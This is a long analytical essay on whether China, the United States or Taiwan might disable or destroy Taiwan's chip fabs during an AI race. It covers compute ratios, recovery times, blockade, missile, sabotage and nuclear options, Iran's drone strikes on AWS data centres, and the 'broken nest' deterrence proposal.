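Huawei has trouble with both parts of an AI processor. Foundries make logic chips with very small features using lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies these machines, and under American pressure the Dutch government has largely blocked their sale to China. The Chinese foundry SMIC instead uses older machines that expose the same layer several times, which is slower and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects Chinese substitutes for ASML's machines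 only after 2030.

High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei even more for now. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips in 2026 will have Chinese-made memory of this type. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind that suits only some tasks, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. That stockpile should run out during 2026. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding its production of high-bandwidth memory, from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 100,000 in 2028. But Epoch AI still expects Huawei to produce only about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028 if it uses no foreign high-bandwidth memory, which would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

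China also still depends on chips from Taiwan. TSMC made many of the logic chips in Huawei's leading product of 2025. Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of wafers through another company, Sophgo, despite American export controls. Those chips are already in China, so a strike on the factories wouldn't affect them, but Huawei couldn't get replacements from TSMC afterward.

Nvidia's processors matter more, and TSMC makes those too. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's AI compute. The Trump administration also announced plans in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China its H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for export there, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. By IFP's count, Nvidia had made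 250,000 H200s for Chinese buyers before it reportedly switched production capacity to Rubin for American customers.

Chinese developers still struggle to replace these chips. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with the help of engineers sent by Huawei, and it went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* adds that DeepSeek also ran its finished models mostly on Western hardware.

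Beijing may be preparing to stop using Taiwan's fabs. According to Hsiao, Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, to make their advanced chips. She takes this as a sign that China doesn't want Taiwan mainly for its fabs. The rule would also give China less to lose if someone destroyed them.

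### The example with estimated numbers

These estimates can replace most of the invented figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million H100 equivalents, which can serve as the stock at the start of 2026. The United States had 72 per cent of that, or about 12.3 million, and China had 10 per cent, or about 1.7 million, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1.

Destroying the fabs at that point could have cut the ratio of American to Chinese computing power by about half. Without a strike, 72 per cent of Nvidia's output for 2026 would have added 16.6 million to the American total, and Huawei's output would have added 0.9 million to China's. The United States would have ended the year ahead by about 11 to 1. If a strike had left it with only a tenth of its new Nvidia chips, the ratio would have been 5.4 to 1.

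China's imports make the strike less attractive. Suppose, for illustration, that without a strike China would have obtained a million H100 equivalents from Nvidia during the year. The ratio would then have been about 8 to 1. A strike would still have brought it to 5.4 to 1, because China would have lost those imports too.

The calculation is rough. It understates what the Americans would lose because it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design, many of which TSMC also makes. It also overstates the loss by leaving out processors that had already left Taiwan and would still arrive. A strike in 2027 would probably give similar ratios, because new chips have remained a roughly constant proportion of the installed stock. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

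In a single month of 2026, Nvidia produces chips with about as much total computing power as all of China had at the start of the year. This is why the United States would lose so much computing power from a strike, but it also helps explain why China couldn't take the lead within a year. A tenth of America's new Nvidia chips would still provide nearly twice as much computing power as Huawei's entire output.

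### How long a recovery would take

The length of the shortage would depend on what the attacker destroyed. Bloomberg Economics thinks that fabs left idle but intact by a blockade could take months to start exporting again. For a war that wrecks the industry, the forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

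The 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with the fabs that exist elsewhere. Bloomberg Economics calculates from 2024 capacity that losing Taiwan would remove 62 per cent of the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips and 31 per cent of less advanced ones. The first figure is lower than the 90 per cent usually quoted for leading-edge chips, probably because it covers a wider range of processes. The remaining supply would still be far more than the world made in the early 2000s. Output could fall that far only if fabs in South Korea and the United States also stopped for lack of Taiwanese materials and parts, and it's hard to see why that would last 15 years.

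But twenty months looks too short. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024, in peacetime and with its own engineers. After a strike, every chipmaker would try to buy the same machines at once, and some of those machines come from a single supplier. Much of TSMC's ability to make working chips depends on the experience of its staff, who might be dead, trapped on the island or unwilling to work. Nvidia couldn't quickly move its orders to Samsung or Intel, because engineers have to rework a chip's design for each foundry's process, which can take more than a year.

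A reasonable guess is therefore that restoring most of the supply of AI processors would take three to five years. Some supply would return sooner, using wafers from Arizona and whatever packaging lines companies could set up quickly.

### The closing window

Some analysts, including Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, think a strike or an invasion would be worthwhile for China only for a limited time. Domino Theory argues that the longer China is short of compute, the stronger its incentive to use Taiwan's position before American AI and Taiwanese chip production give the United States an insurmountable lead.

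In the invented example, a strike cuts the leader's advantage from 8:1 to 4.4:1 when 90 of its 100 new units come from Taiwan. If only 60 came from Taiwan, the ratio after a strike would be 5.6:1, and with 30 it would be 6.8:1. Each fab that the Americans build and supply at home therefore reduces the incentive to attack.

But this happens slowly. If the United States will have only about a tenth of world chip output in 2030, that gives a Chinese planner little reason to strike this year rather than next. The growth of the installed stock is a better reason to hurry, because an attack on Taiwan cannot destroy chips that have already reached America, and more now arrive each year than the country had at the start of that year. Suppose the yearly additions stay the same and no chips fail. If the rival strikes at once, after two years the leader has 120 units and the rival 35, a ratio of 3.4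 to 1. If the rival waits a year before striking, the leader has 210 units at the end of the same period and the ratio is 6 to 1.

China's progress in chipmaking gives it a reason to wait before striking the fabs. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* points out that the United States would become much more vulnerable if China stopped relying on Taiwanese manufacturing significantly faster than the United States did. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. If a strike then cut Nvidia to a tenth of its 2028 output, China would be making more new AI compute than Nvidia. However, the United States would still have its chips from earlier years, and more Arizona fabs would be running by then.

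An early strike would leave the United States with fewer chips, but China would be better able to exploit the shortage after a later one, so there is no particular date after which a strike stops being useful to China. A Chinese government that was confident in its own chip industry could reasonably wait, but one that expected superintelligence before 2030 couldn't count on having enough time.

### What China would lose

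Bloomberg Economics has published the most detailed recent estimates of economic damage. They cover two scenarios relevant to the fabs: a US–China war and a blockade of Taiwan.

| Loss of GDP in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% (assumed) | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |

In both cases the economists assume that the crisis lasts a year and that factories using chips cut production in line with the fall in supply. In the war they also assume that trade between the United States and China stops completely, that neither country attacks the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. The world's loss is about $10.6 trillion. If every industry that depends on chips stopped entirely, the loss would exceed 15 per cent of GDP. Stockpiles could reduce the damage.

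Like the blockade scenario, a strike on the fabs alone would cut off Taiwan's chips without necessarily ending all trade between the US and China. But unlike a blockade, which a government can lift, the damage would keep the fabs shut for years, so the losses would continue into the second and third years.

China loses more than the United States in both scenarios. In the blockade, its loss as a share of GDP is about 2.8 times as large, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks. Both teams trace chips through the same general kind of data, tables that record how much each industry buys from the others, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But it makes sense that China would lose more, because Chinese factories put chips into a large share of the world's phones, computers and appliances, and many of those factories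 would have to slow down or close.

Other estimates for the United States are higher. The chip industry's own 2022 report, which Jacobs cites, projected that American output would fall by 11 per cent if Taiwan's chips stopped coming. According to SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, the report projected even steeper losses in China. Rhodium Group, a research firm that has made its own estimates, warns that crucial data on chip supply chains isn't public and that knock-on effects are very hard to measure. Any of these percentages could be off by more than a few points, but a severe recession in both countries seems close to certain.

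An earlier Bloomberg study, *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, argued that such a high cost gives every government a strong incentive to avoid a crisis. That holds in normal times, but leaders who believed that losing the AI race meant losing their independence might accept a deep recession, as governments have often done in wartime. They might care more about which country could bear it longer. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and industry representatives looked for ways to respond to such a disruption and generally found no good short-term options. RAND concluded that the countries best able to withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips would have the upper hand. The GDP estimates suggest that China isn't one of them, though an authoritarian government may be able to suppress discontent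 for longer than an elected one.

### Whether a strike would turn the race around

For the first few years, a strike would narrow the gap in computing power and slow both countries down. The United States would lose most of its new chips, and China would lose its chip imports. China would overtake the United States in computing power only if the shortage lasted for years while its own chip production multiplied.

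One way this could happen is through smuggled memory. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could reach about 11 million H100 equivalents in 2028 if it smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese companies could supply, though it considers smuggling on that scale implausible. It might be less implausible after a strike, because South Korean memory makers would have lost many of their customers. The United States could buy up the memory itself. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might also cut off China's remaining access to foreign chips, and so keep a good part of its advantage in compute.

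Shrinking America's advantage in compute might be enough to change who wins the race. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, even though China has roughly a seventh of America's computing power. Progress clearly depends only loosely on compute, and nobody can say with much confidence how many months of its lead America would lose if its advantage fell from 8:1 to about 5:1. A Chinese planner could see a chance of closing a gap of a few months, but could not count on it.

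The strike would achieve least if the leader were already close to superintelligence. Suppose the leader in the invented example needs only three more months. It expects 25 new units in that time, 22.5 of them from Taiwan. If the chips for the first two months have already left the island, the strike removes only the third month's supply, 7.5 units. The leader has 117.5 units instead of 125, about 6 per cent less, and could probably make up the difference by taking chips from other users.

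A strike on the fabs would help a losing power most two or three years before the end of the race, when its leaders would know least about who would win or whether superintelligence was coming at all. By the time they could be sure, most of the chips that mattered would be in American data centres.

There are two exceptions. The leader might need a new data centre that was still waiting for its chips, in which case losing a few months' supply could delay the decisive training run. It might also need far more chips to use a superintelligence than to create one, since each copy at work in a laboratory or a weapons programme needs its own computing power. Destroying the fabs could then limit what the leader did with its superintelligence in the first few years, even though the attack came too late to stop it from winning the race.

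## Why stopping the fabs would not require a nuclear weapon

A government could cause this shortage without nuclear weapons. Fabs are large, fixed buildings full of sensitive machines, and earthquakes and power cuts have stopped them repeatedly. Keeping them stopped would be harder, but an attacker would have to do it, because losing a few weeks of production would hardly affect the AI race.

### What accidents have done

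The worst interruption to Taiwan's chip production so far came from the earthquake of September 1999, which killed about 2,400 people. The science park in Hsinchu, then the centre of the island's chip industry, lost power for several days, and its fabs took roughly one to two weeks to return to near-normal production. Estimates of the park's losses ran to hundreds of millions of dollars.

Fabs have become better at coping since then. The earthquake of April 2024 was the strongest in Taiwan for 25 years, yet TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its machines running again within ten hours and all of them within about three days. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Estimates TWD 127.7 Billion Damage from Taiwan Earthquake... Price Increase Expected* reported no structural damage and no harm to the most advanced lithography machines. (The headline confuses Korean won with Taiwan dollars. The loss was about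 NT$3 billion, or roughly $90 million.)

A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost TSMC more. The company evacuated staff and halted production at sites in central and southern Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* repeated a press estimate of the number of wafers at risk, while TSMC (2025) said only that it had scrapped "a certain number" of wafers. TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) reported that normal production resumed within a few days. The Taipei Times (2025) put the loss at NT$5.3 billion ($161 million), less than 1 per cent of the revenue TSMC expected for the quarter. TSMC's annual report gives the losses from both earthquakes after insurance payouts, so the full damage was somewhat greater.

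Power cuts can do more harm than shaking. They often ruin wafers that are partway through a step, and engineers have to check and recalibrate the machines before using them again. In 2019 a 13-minute power cut disrupted memory-chip factories in Yokkaichi, Japan, for about a month. During a winter storm in February 2021, Samsung shut down its fab in Austin, Texas, because the city was short of electricity. Samsung had some warning and the building stayed intact, but the fab still took more than a month to recover. The company estimated the loss at roughly $270 million to $360 million.

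A fab is easy to interrupt, but an intact one usually recovers within days or weeks. In the previous section's invented example, the leader expects 90 units of computing power a year from Taiwan. A two-week stoppage would deprive it of about 3.5 of the 200 units it would otherwise have at the end of the year, and TSMC could probably make up some of that later. To change the course of the race, an attacker would have to stop production for much longer than any of these accidents did.

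### Six ways to stop production

China, the likelier attacker, would have roughly six options.

| Method | How soon production or exports stop | Can China undo it? | Can China deny it? | What it signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine or blockade | Days for exports, weeks for production | Yes, by letting ships through | No | Pressure, with room to bargain |
| Cyberattack | Hours | Usually, since most damage is repairable | Yes, at least at first | Little, unless China claims it |
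| Covert sabotage | Hours or days | Depends on the damage | Yes, at least at first | Little, unless China claims it |
| Conventional missiles | Minutes or hours | No | No | Willingness to risk a war |
| Invasion | Days | Only if the fabs survive | No | Determination to rule the island |
| Nuclear attack | At once | No | No | Willingness to risk nuclear war |

The times are rough judgements and count from the start of the attack. They leave out preparation, which would be longest for an invasion.

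The methods China could deny, such as cyberattacks and sabotage, are the least likely to keep the fabs closed for long. In August 2018 a computer virus accidentally spread through TSMC's fabs after staff installed software on new equipment without scanning it first, and TSMC needed about three days to recover. A deliberate cyberattack or a saboteur could do more damage, but one incident would probably stop production for only weeks or months. To keep the fabs closed for years, China would have to attack repeatedly, and after a few incidents it could no longer pass them off as accidents.

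Secrecy would also make the attacks less useful for changing US policy. If China wants Washington to sell it more chips, for instance, Washington has to know who is responsible and how to make the attacks stop.

A quarantine or blockade is better suited to bargaining than a missile attack. In a quarantine, China's coastguard would stop and inspect ships while claiming to enforce customs or safety rules. A blockade would use the armed forces to close Taiwan's ports and airspace, and most governments would consider it an act of war. In either case China could offer to release the chips in return for a share of them, whereas a missile attack would leave no chips to offer. But China would have to keep a blockade going for years to reduce American computing power as much as a missile attack would, and the United States would have that time to break it or punish China for it.

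Of the non-nuclear options, missiles would stop production fastest. China already has the world's largest force of conventional ballistic and cruise missiles (Collins and Erickson, 2024, *Annexation of Taiwan*). Destroyed machines would take years to replace, unlike machines that had only been shaken. China might intend an attack on the fabs alone to be limited, but Taiwan and the United States couldn't know in the first hours whether an invasion was about to follow.

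An invasion would probably stop production within days, because staff would stay at home and cargo ships would stay away. It is the only one of these options that might give China the fabs themselves. But captured fabs would be useful only if skilled engineers kept working and foreign suppliers kept delivering, as Yadav and Reason note in a study for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, and neither seems likely after a war.

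Conventional missiles would suit China best if it wanted only to slow American AI, while a blockade or an invasion would suit it best if it also wanted Taiwan. None of these involves a nuclear weapon, so an American president who responded with a nuclear strike would be the first to use nuclear weapons in the war. A threat to do that is less credible than a threat to answer a nuclear attack in kind.

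### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran is so far the only state to have openly attacked an American company's computing infrastructure in wartime. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The next morning, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether that drone was aimed at the site.

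The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centers damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and the water used to put out the fires caused more damage. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. People in the UAE couldn't use some banking and food-delivery apps. Within two days Amazon was warning customers to expect a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

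Some of the damage was permanent. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On 21 July, after a June agreement to end the war had broken down, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody could independently verify this, according to Altawell's *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026), though later satellite images showed extensive damage. On 15 September AWS said it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones. Most customers had moved elsewhere by then.

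The American response is hard to separate from the rest of the war. On 11 March a missile hit a Tehran data centre belonging to Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of much of Iran's military, according to The Jerusalem Post. An analysis republished by Georgia Tech says American or Israeli forces apparently fired it. Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* describes a US strike on an Iranian data centre, presumably this one, as a response to Iran's attacks. But when American forces carried out a heavy round of strikes on 29 July, eight days after the attack that Iran claimed in Bahrain, CENTCOM's *U.S. Strikes IRGC Targets After Attempted Iranian Attacks* (2026) cited attempted missile attacks on American forces as the reason. There is little public evidence that the loss of the data centres by itself changed what the United States did.

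Iran seems to have attacked the data centres for reasons other than slowing American AI. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Iran wanted to harm the Gulf states and the United States, hit or learn about military computing, and disrupt daily life. Iran may also have chosen data centres because they were easy to hit. It launched thousands of drones and missiles at the UAE and Bahrain, but only four struck data centres, according to the Georgia Tech analysis.

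The most useful lesson for Taiwan is how much lasting damage a few cheap drones did to buildings simpler than fabs. The strikes also seem to have made some investors more cautious. OpenAI had still not signed a lease for a huge data-centre complex planned in the UAE, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, although Amazon and Microsoft were going ahead in Saudi Arabia. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran failed to achieve its aims. But TSMC's customers might well be less forgiving than investors in the Gulf if TSMC proposed to rebuild within range of the missiles that had just destroyed its fabs.

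The two cases differ in other ways. Iran was already under attack when it struck, whereas China would be starting a war. Amazon's customers could move their data to other regions, but Nvidia could not move most of its orders elsewhere. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) compares dependence on overseas data centres with dependence on Taiwan's chipmaking. It calls the analogy useful but imperfect, because AI data centres are unlikely ever to be as concentrated as chipmaking is in Taiwan. An attack on the fabs would therefore hurt the United States far more than Iran's strike did and give it a stronger reason to respond.

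Washington would also have a stronger reason to hold back against China than it had against Iran. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so American forces could bomb it for weeks without risking a nuclear attack on American cities. Bombing China would carry that risk, so the war with Iran is weak evidence of what Washington would do after a Chinese attack.

The legality of an attack would also be unclear. According to Just Security, a building is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. China could point out that the fabs make chips for American weapons. The argument that they might one day help to produce a superintelligence would be much weaker, because the law doesn't accept speculative advantages. But the law would be very unlikely to stop a leader who feared for his country's survival.

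### What a nuclear attack would add

Conventional missiles could close the fabs for years, so a nuclear attack would add little to the chip shortage. It would slow the recovery mainly by killing more of TSMC's engineers.

A nuclear attack on the fabs would kill far more people than a conventional one. Most of Taiwan's people live along its western side, where the main fabs also stand, close to cities. The Hiroshima bomb had the power of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT and killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. Most Chinese warheads are probably more than ten times as powerful. Deaths don't rise in proportion to explosive power, but a nuclear attack on several sites could plausibly kill hundreds of thousands of people, and perhaps more than a million.

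A nuclear explosion near the ground also throws up radioactive dust, which falls downwind. Depending on the weather, this fallout could reach Japan's southern islands, the Philippines or China's own Fujian province, which is across the strait from Taiwan and has about 40 million people.

Even a conventional strike on the fabs would conflict with China's aim of ruling Taiwan, and a nuclear attack would defeat that aim. Collins and Erickson describe Beijing's objective as political control of the island with as little escalation as possible. A nuclear attack would invite escalation and leave China trying to govern the survivors, after telling its own public for decades that the people of Taiwan were compatriots.

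The damage to China's position elsewhere might last even longer. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Governments that might have stayed neutral during a blockade would find it much harder to do so after a nuclear attack on a place without nuclear weapons. Collins and Erickson think that even a conventional takeover of Taiwan could lead Japan and South Korea to seriously consider building nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack would give them a far stronger reason, and China could end up with two more nuclear-armed neighbours.

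### Whether China's pledge covers Taiwan

In October 1964, on the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The English text of its 2019 defence white paper commits it to "no first use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances". In the same sentence, China also promises never to use or threaten to use them "against non-nuclear-weapon states or nuclear-weapon-free zones".

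Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, but Beijing says it is a province of China and not a state. In 1996 Sha Zukang, a senior Chinese arms-control official, reportedly concluded from this that China's no-first-use policy didn't apply to Taiwan. In 1999 a Foreign Ministry spokesman took the opposite position, saying that China wouldn't use nuclear weapons against countries or regions without them, "let alone against our Taiwan compatriots".

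The Foreign Ministry's reading fits the text better. Sha's argument could create a gap in the second promise, which is about states, but the first has no exception for China's own territory, and "any circumstances" seems to leave no room for one. The dispute probably matters less than it seems, because the wording of a white paper would hardly restrain a Chinese government willing to drop a nuclear weapon on Taiwan, and nobody could enforce the pledge.

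Other governments still have some reason to believe the pledge, because China has long built its forces to match it. China has kept most of its warheads apart from their launchers, which makes sense for a country that expects only to retaliate. As it moves away from that practice, outsiders have less evidence that it would keep the pledge.

### The case for using one anyway

The best argument for nuclear use is about coercion rather than destroying the fabs. China could explode a single weapon over an empty stretch of sea, killing few people or none, to convince Taiwan that resistance was hopeless and the United States that helping Taiwan could lead to nuclear war. If both gave in, China would get the island with its fabs undamaged, which would be unlikely in an invasion. Chinese leaders might think the gamble reasonable if they believed they cared far more about Taiwan than Americans did.

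A demonstration nuclear blast would not stop chip production. If Taiwan still refused to surrender, China would have to choose between backing down and using a nuclear weapon on people. It would already have broken its no-first-use pledge and suffered much of the diplomatic damage. It would also have given up a useful advantage, because the United States could respond with a nuclear weapon without being the first to use one.

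China would risk less by threatening to use nuclear weapons than by using them. Russia has made nuclear threats throughout its war in Ukraine, and the United States and its allies have sent weapons but no troops to fight. They had other reasons for staying out, so nobody can say how much the threats achieved. China could do the same by putting its missile forces on alert or letting officials hint at nuclear use. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States attacked Chinese territory with conventional ones in a war over Taiwan. He said he was speaking for himself, and the government reaffirmed its no-first-use policy.

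A nuclear attack on American forces in the Pacific would be a much worse way to keep the United States out. It would kill Americans while Washington might still be undecided about whether to fight, and give the president a direct reason to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Urgency is also a weak reason to use a nuclear weapon instead of conventional missiles. A leader who thought his rival was weeks away from superintelligence might worry that Taiwan's air defences would shoot down some conventional missiles, whereas only one nuclear missile would need to get through. But by then the chips that mattered would already have left the fabs.

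A nuclear attack on Taiwan to stop chip production therefore looks very unlikely, even from a government desperate enough to attack the fabs. Chinese leaders who had started a conventional war over the island and were losing it might be more willing to use nuclear weapons, because they could be fighting to stay in power.

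## When the United States or Taiwan would destroy the fabs

Taiwan or the United States might also want to destroy Taiwan's fabs if Chinese troops were about to capture them. Some Americans think the two governments should promise this in advance to give China less reason to invade.

### The broken nest

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) is the best-known case for such a promise. It appeared in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College.

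Their argument assumes that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if American forces intervened. A Chinese analyst with connections in the navy told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. A 14-hour invasion across 160 kilometres of sea is hard to believe, but the argument only requires Chinese leaders to believe that they would win.

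If China's leaders believe they could take Taiwan, deterrence by denial fails. An American threat to fight a great-power war over the island isn't very credible either, and carrying it out would be ruinous. McKinney and Harris therefore propose deterrence by punishment without American military force, so that China could take the island but would lose more than it gained.

The main harm to China would be the loss of TSMC's fabs, which the United States and Taiwan would plan to destroy if China invaded. In 2020 China made only 6 per cent of the semiconductors it used, and TSMC was its most important supplier. Losing TSMC would therefore cripple China's high-tech industry during the war and damage it for years afterwards. The Communist Party bases much of its claim to rule on economic growth, so its leaders would have reason to fear this.

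The proposal has several other parts:

- Taiwan would buy weapons suited to resisting a landing, such as truck-mounted anti-ship missiles and sea mines, and prepare its people for guerrilla warfare.
- It would publicise plans to fire missiles at fabs on the mainland, including SMIC's in Shanghai.
- The United States and its allies would prepare sanctions on chip exports to China.
- Washington might signal that an invasion would free Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons.

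McKinney and Harris say that none of these punishments would be enough alone. They also want Washington to reassure China by stating plainly that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence. The aim is to make the island "unwantable" again. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, that he wouldn't want Taiwan if the Americans handed it over then, because it was full of counter-revolutionaries.

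### Who would carry it out

Taiwan would have little reason to carry out the threat to destroy its fabs once an invasion had begun. The threat would already have failed to deter China, and blowing up the fabs would only destroy the livelihoods of people who might soon have to live under Chinese rule. Chinese leaders could work this out in advance.

McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the fabs once an invasion was confirmed. Taiwan's leaders could also declare publicly that they would never let the industry fall into enemy hands, which would make backing down embarrassing. The United States and its allies could offer refuge to Taiwanese chip engineers and plan their evacuation.

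The automatic mechanism is the weakest of these ideas. It would need a way to determine whether a blockade, or a landing on one of Taiwan's small outlying islands, counted as an invasion. If officials decided during the crisis, they could hesitate, and the mechanism wouldn't be automatic. If sensors triggered it, a false alarm could destroy the factories that make most of the world's leading-edge chips.

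The article's precedent is Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron-ore mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. Germany never invaded, but Sweden also sold it ore for most of the war, so Germany could get what it needed without fighting. The Swedish case suggests that a threat to destroy something works better when the other side can still buy it. American export controls now largely prevent China from buying the best chips.

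Once China held Taiwan, the United States would already have lost its supply of Taiwanese chips, so bombing the fabs would reduce its computing power little further. But American aircraft would then be attacking Chinese troops on land that Beijing considers its own. If an American president ordered the bombing before China took the island, the United States would be attacking Taiwan, its partner.

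In 2023 Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to President Trump, argued for destroying the fabs and compared this to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. After France surrendered, Britain feared that Germany would take the ships. Its attack on the main squadron, in Algeria, killed nearly 1,300 French sailors, who had been allies only weeks before. The ships were still under French control, so the comparison fits an attack on the fabs before Chinese troops reached them.

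Taiwanese officials have rejected that idea. In May 2023 Seth Moulton, an American congressman, said one idea under discussion was to tell China that the United States would blow up TSMC if China invaded Taiwan, though he didn't say it was the best one. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that his forces wouldn't tolerate anyone blowing up Taiwan's facilities.

### Switching the machines off

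ASML and TSMC may already have a less violent method. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the companies could remotely disable ASML's most advanced lithography machines if China invaded. After American officials raised concerns, ASML reportedly assured Dutch officials that it could do this.

How the switch works isn't public. If it depends on a command sent from abroad, China could block the command by cutting Taiwan's internet cables first. A machine that locked itself unless it regularly received permission to run would avoid that problem, but then any long break in communications could stop production. A software lock also leaves the hardware intact, so Chinese engineers could try to bypass the lock or take the machines apart to learn how they work.

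However, ASML could presumably unlock the machines after a false alarm or a failed invasion. This makes a threat to disable them more believable than a threat to blow them up, because a mistake would do much less damage, but it also makes the threat less frightening.

### Whether captured fabs would work

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that destroying the fabs is unnecessary because they would stop working anyway if captured. They need machinery, spare parts and servicing from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Washington could forbid those companies to supply them. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, similarly told legislators that TSMC couldn't make advanced chips without foreign equipment, so nobody needed to destroy its fabs.

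The fabs would also run short of materials, because they use light-sensitive chemicals, many of them from Japan, that last only months. China would also need TSMC's engineers, who might flee or refuse to work.

China might still benefit from capturing the fabs. It could dismantle some machines to repair others, and the lines that make older chips would be easier to keep running. Companies also evade embargoes, as Huawei did when it bought TSMC wafers through Sophgo, although secretly bringing in ASML technicians would be harder than smuggling processors. Over several years, Chinese toolmakers might learn enough from captured equipment to make replacements before the 2030s.

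Destroying the fabs would deny China a modest benefit, most of it years away, so threatening to destroy them adds only a little deterrence. Suppose Chinese planners thought they had a one-in-five chance of getting the captured fabs back into full production. The threat would remove that chance, but it wouldn't make the chip shortage much worse, because an invasion would cause the shortage anyway.

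Washington also has a reason to wait. If the fabs stood idle under Chinese control, an American president could watch for signs that production was restarting, such as heavy electricity use, before deciding whether to bomb them. But the delay would give China time to build up air defences around them.

### What Beijing wants, and what Taiwan would think

The Council on Foreign Relations also doubts that chips matter much to China's decision. China wanted Taiwan long before the island made semiconductors and would want it just as much if it were poor and agricultural. A Chinese government that had decided to use force would already have accepted the economic cost.

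McKinney and Harris say Chinese leaders have to weigh Taiwan against growth and stability at home, and have tolerated the present arrangement for decades. They don't claim that China wants Taiwan for its chips. They seem right about that tradeoff, because a government indifferent to growth and stability would probably have attacked already. But a war would bring China a severe recession even if no one deliberately destroyed the fabs. A leader willing to accept that recession is unlikely to call off an attack because the fabs would be destroyed rather than left idle.

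Talking about destroying the fabs also does political harm. In February 2023 Chinese state media began discussing an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, repeated the accusation the next month. When Taiwan's president later gave O'Brien an award, the Chinese foreign ministry said her party was selling Taiwan away. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, such talk makes Taiwanese people trust the United States less and weakens their will to resist. This is a serious problem for the broken-nest proposal, which also depends on their being ready for a guerrilla war.

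The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan needs chips for its own missiles, so destroying TSMC would weaken its defence. This objection is less convincing because chips take so long to make that Taiwan would have to fight the first months of a war with the weapons it already had. The article argues for a chip embargo on China instead, which would at least leave the fabs standing.

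### A threat that a losing power might welcome

The AI race creates another problem for the proposal, which McKinney and Harris made in 2021, a year before Washington cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. Losing TSMC would now set American AI back more than Chinese AI, whoever destroyed the fabs.

A Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI might therefore find the threat attractive. If Taiwan had installed a mechanism to destroy its fabs automatically, China could even trigger it by staging a convincing invasion scare. China would still suffer a deep recession, so this would make sense only to leaders who cared more about the race than about the economy, the same leaders who would consider a missile strike on the fabs.

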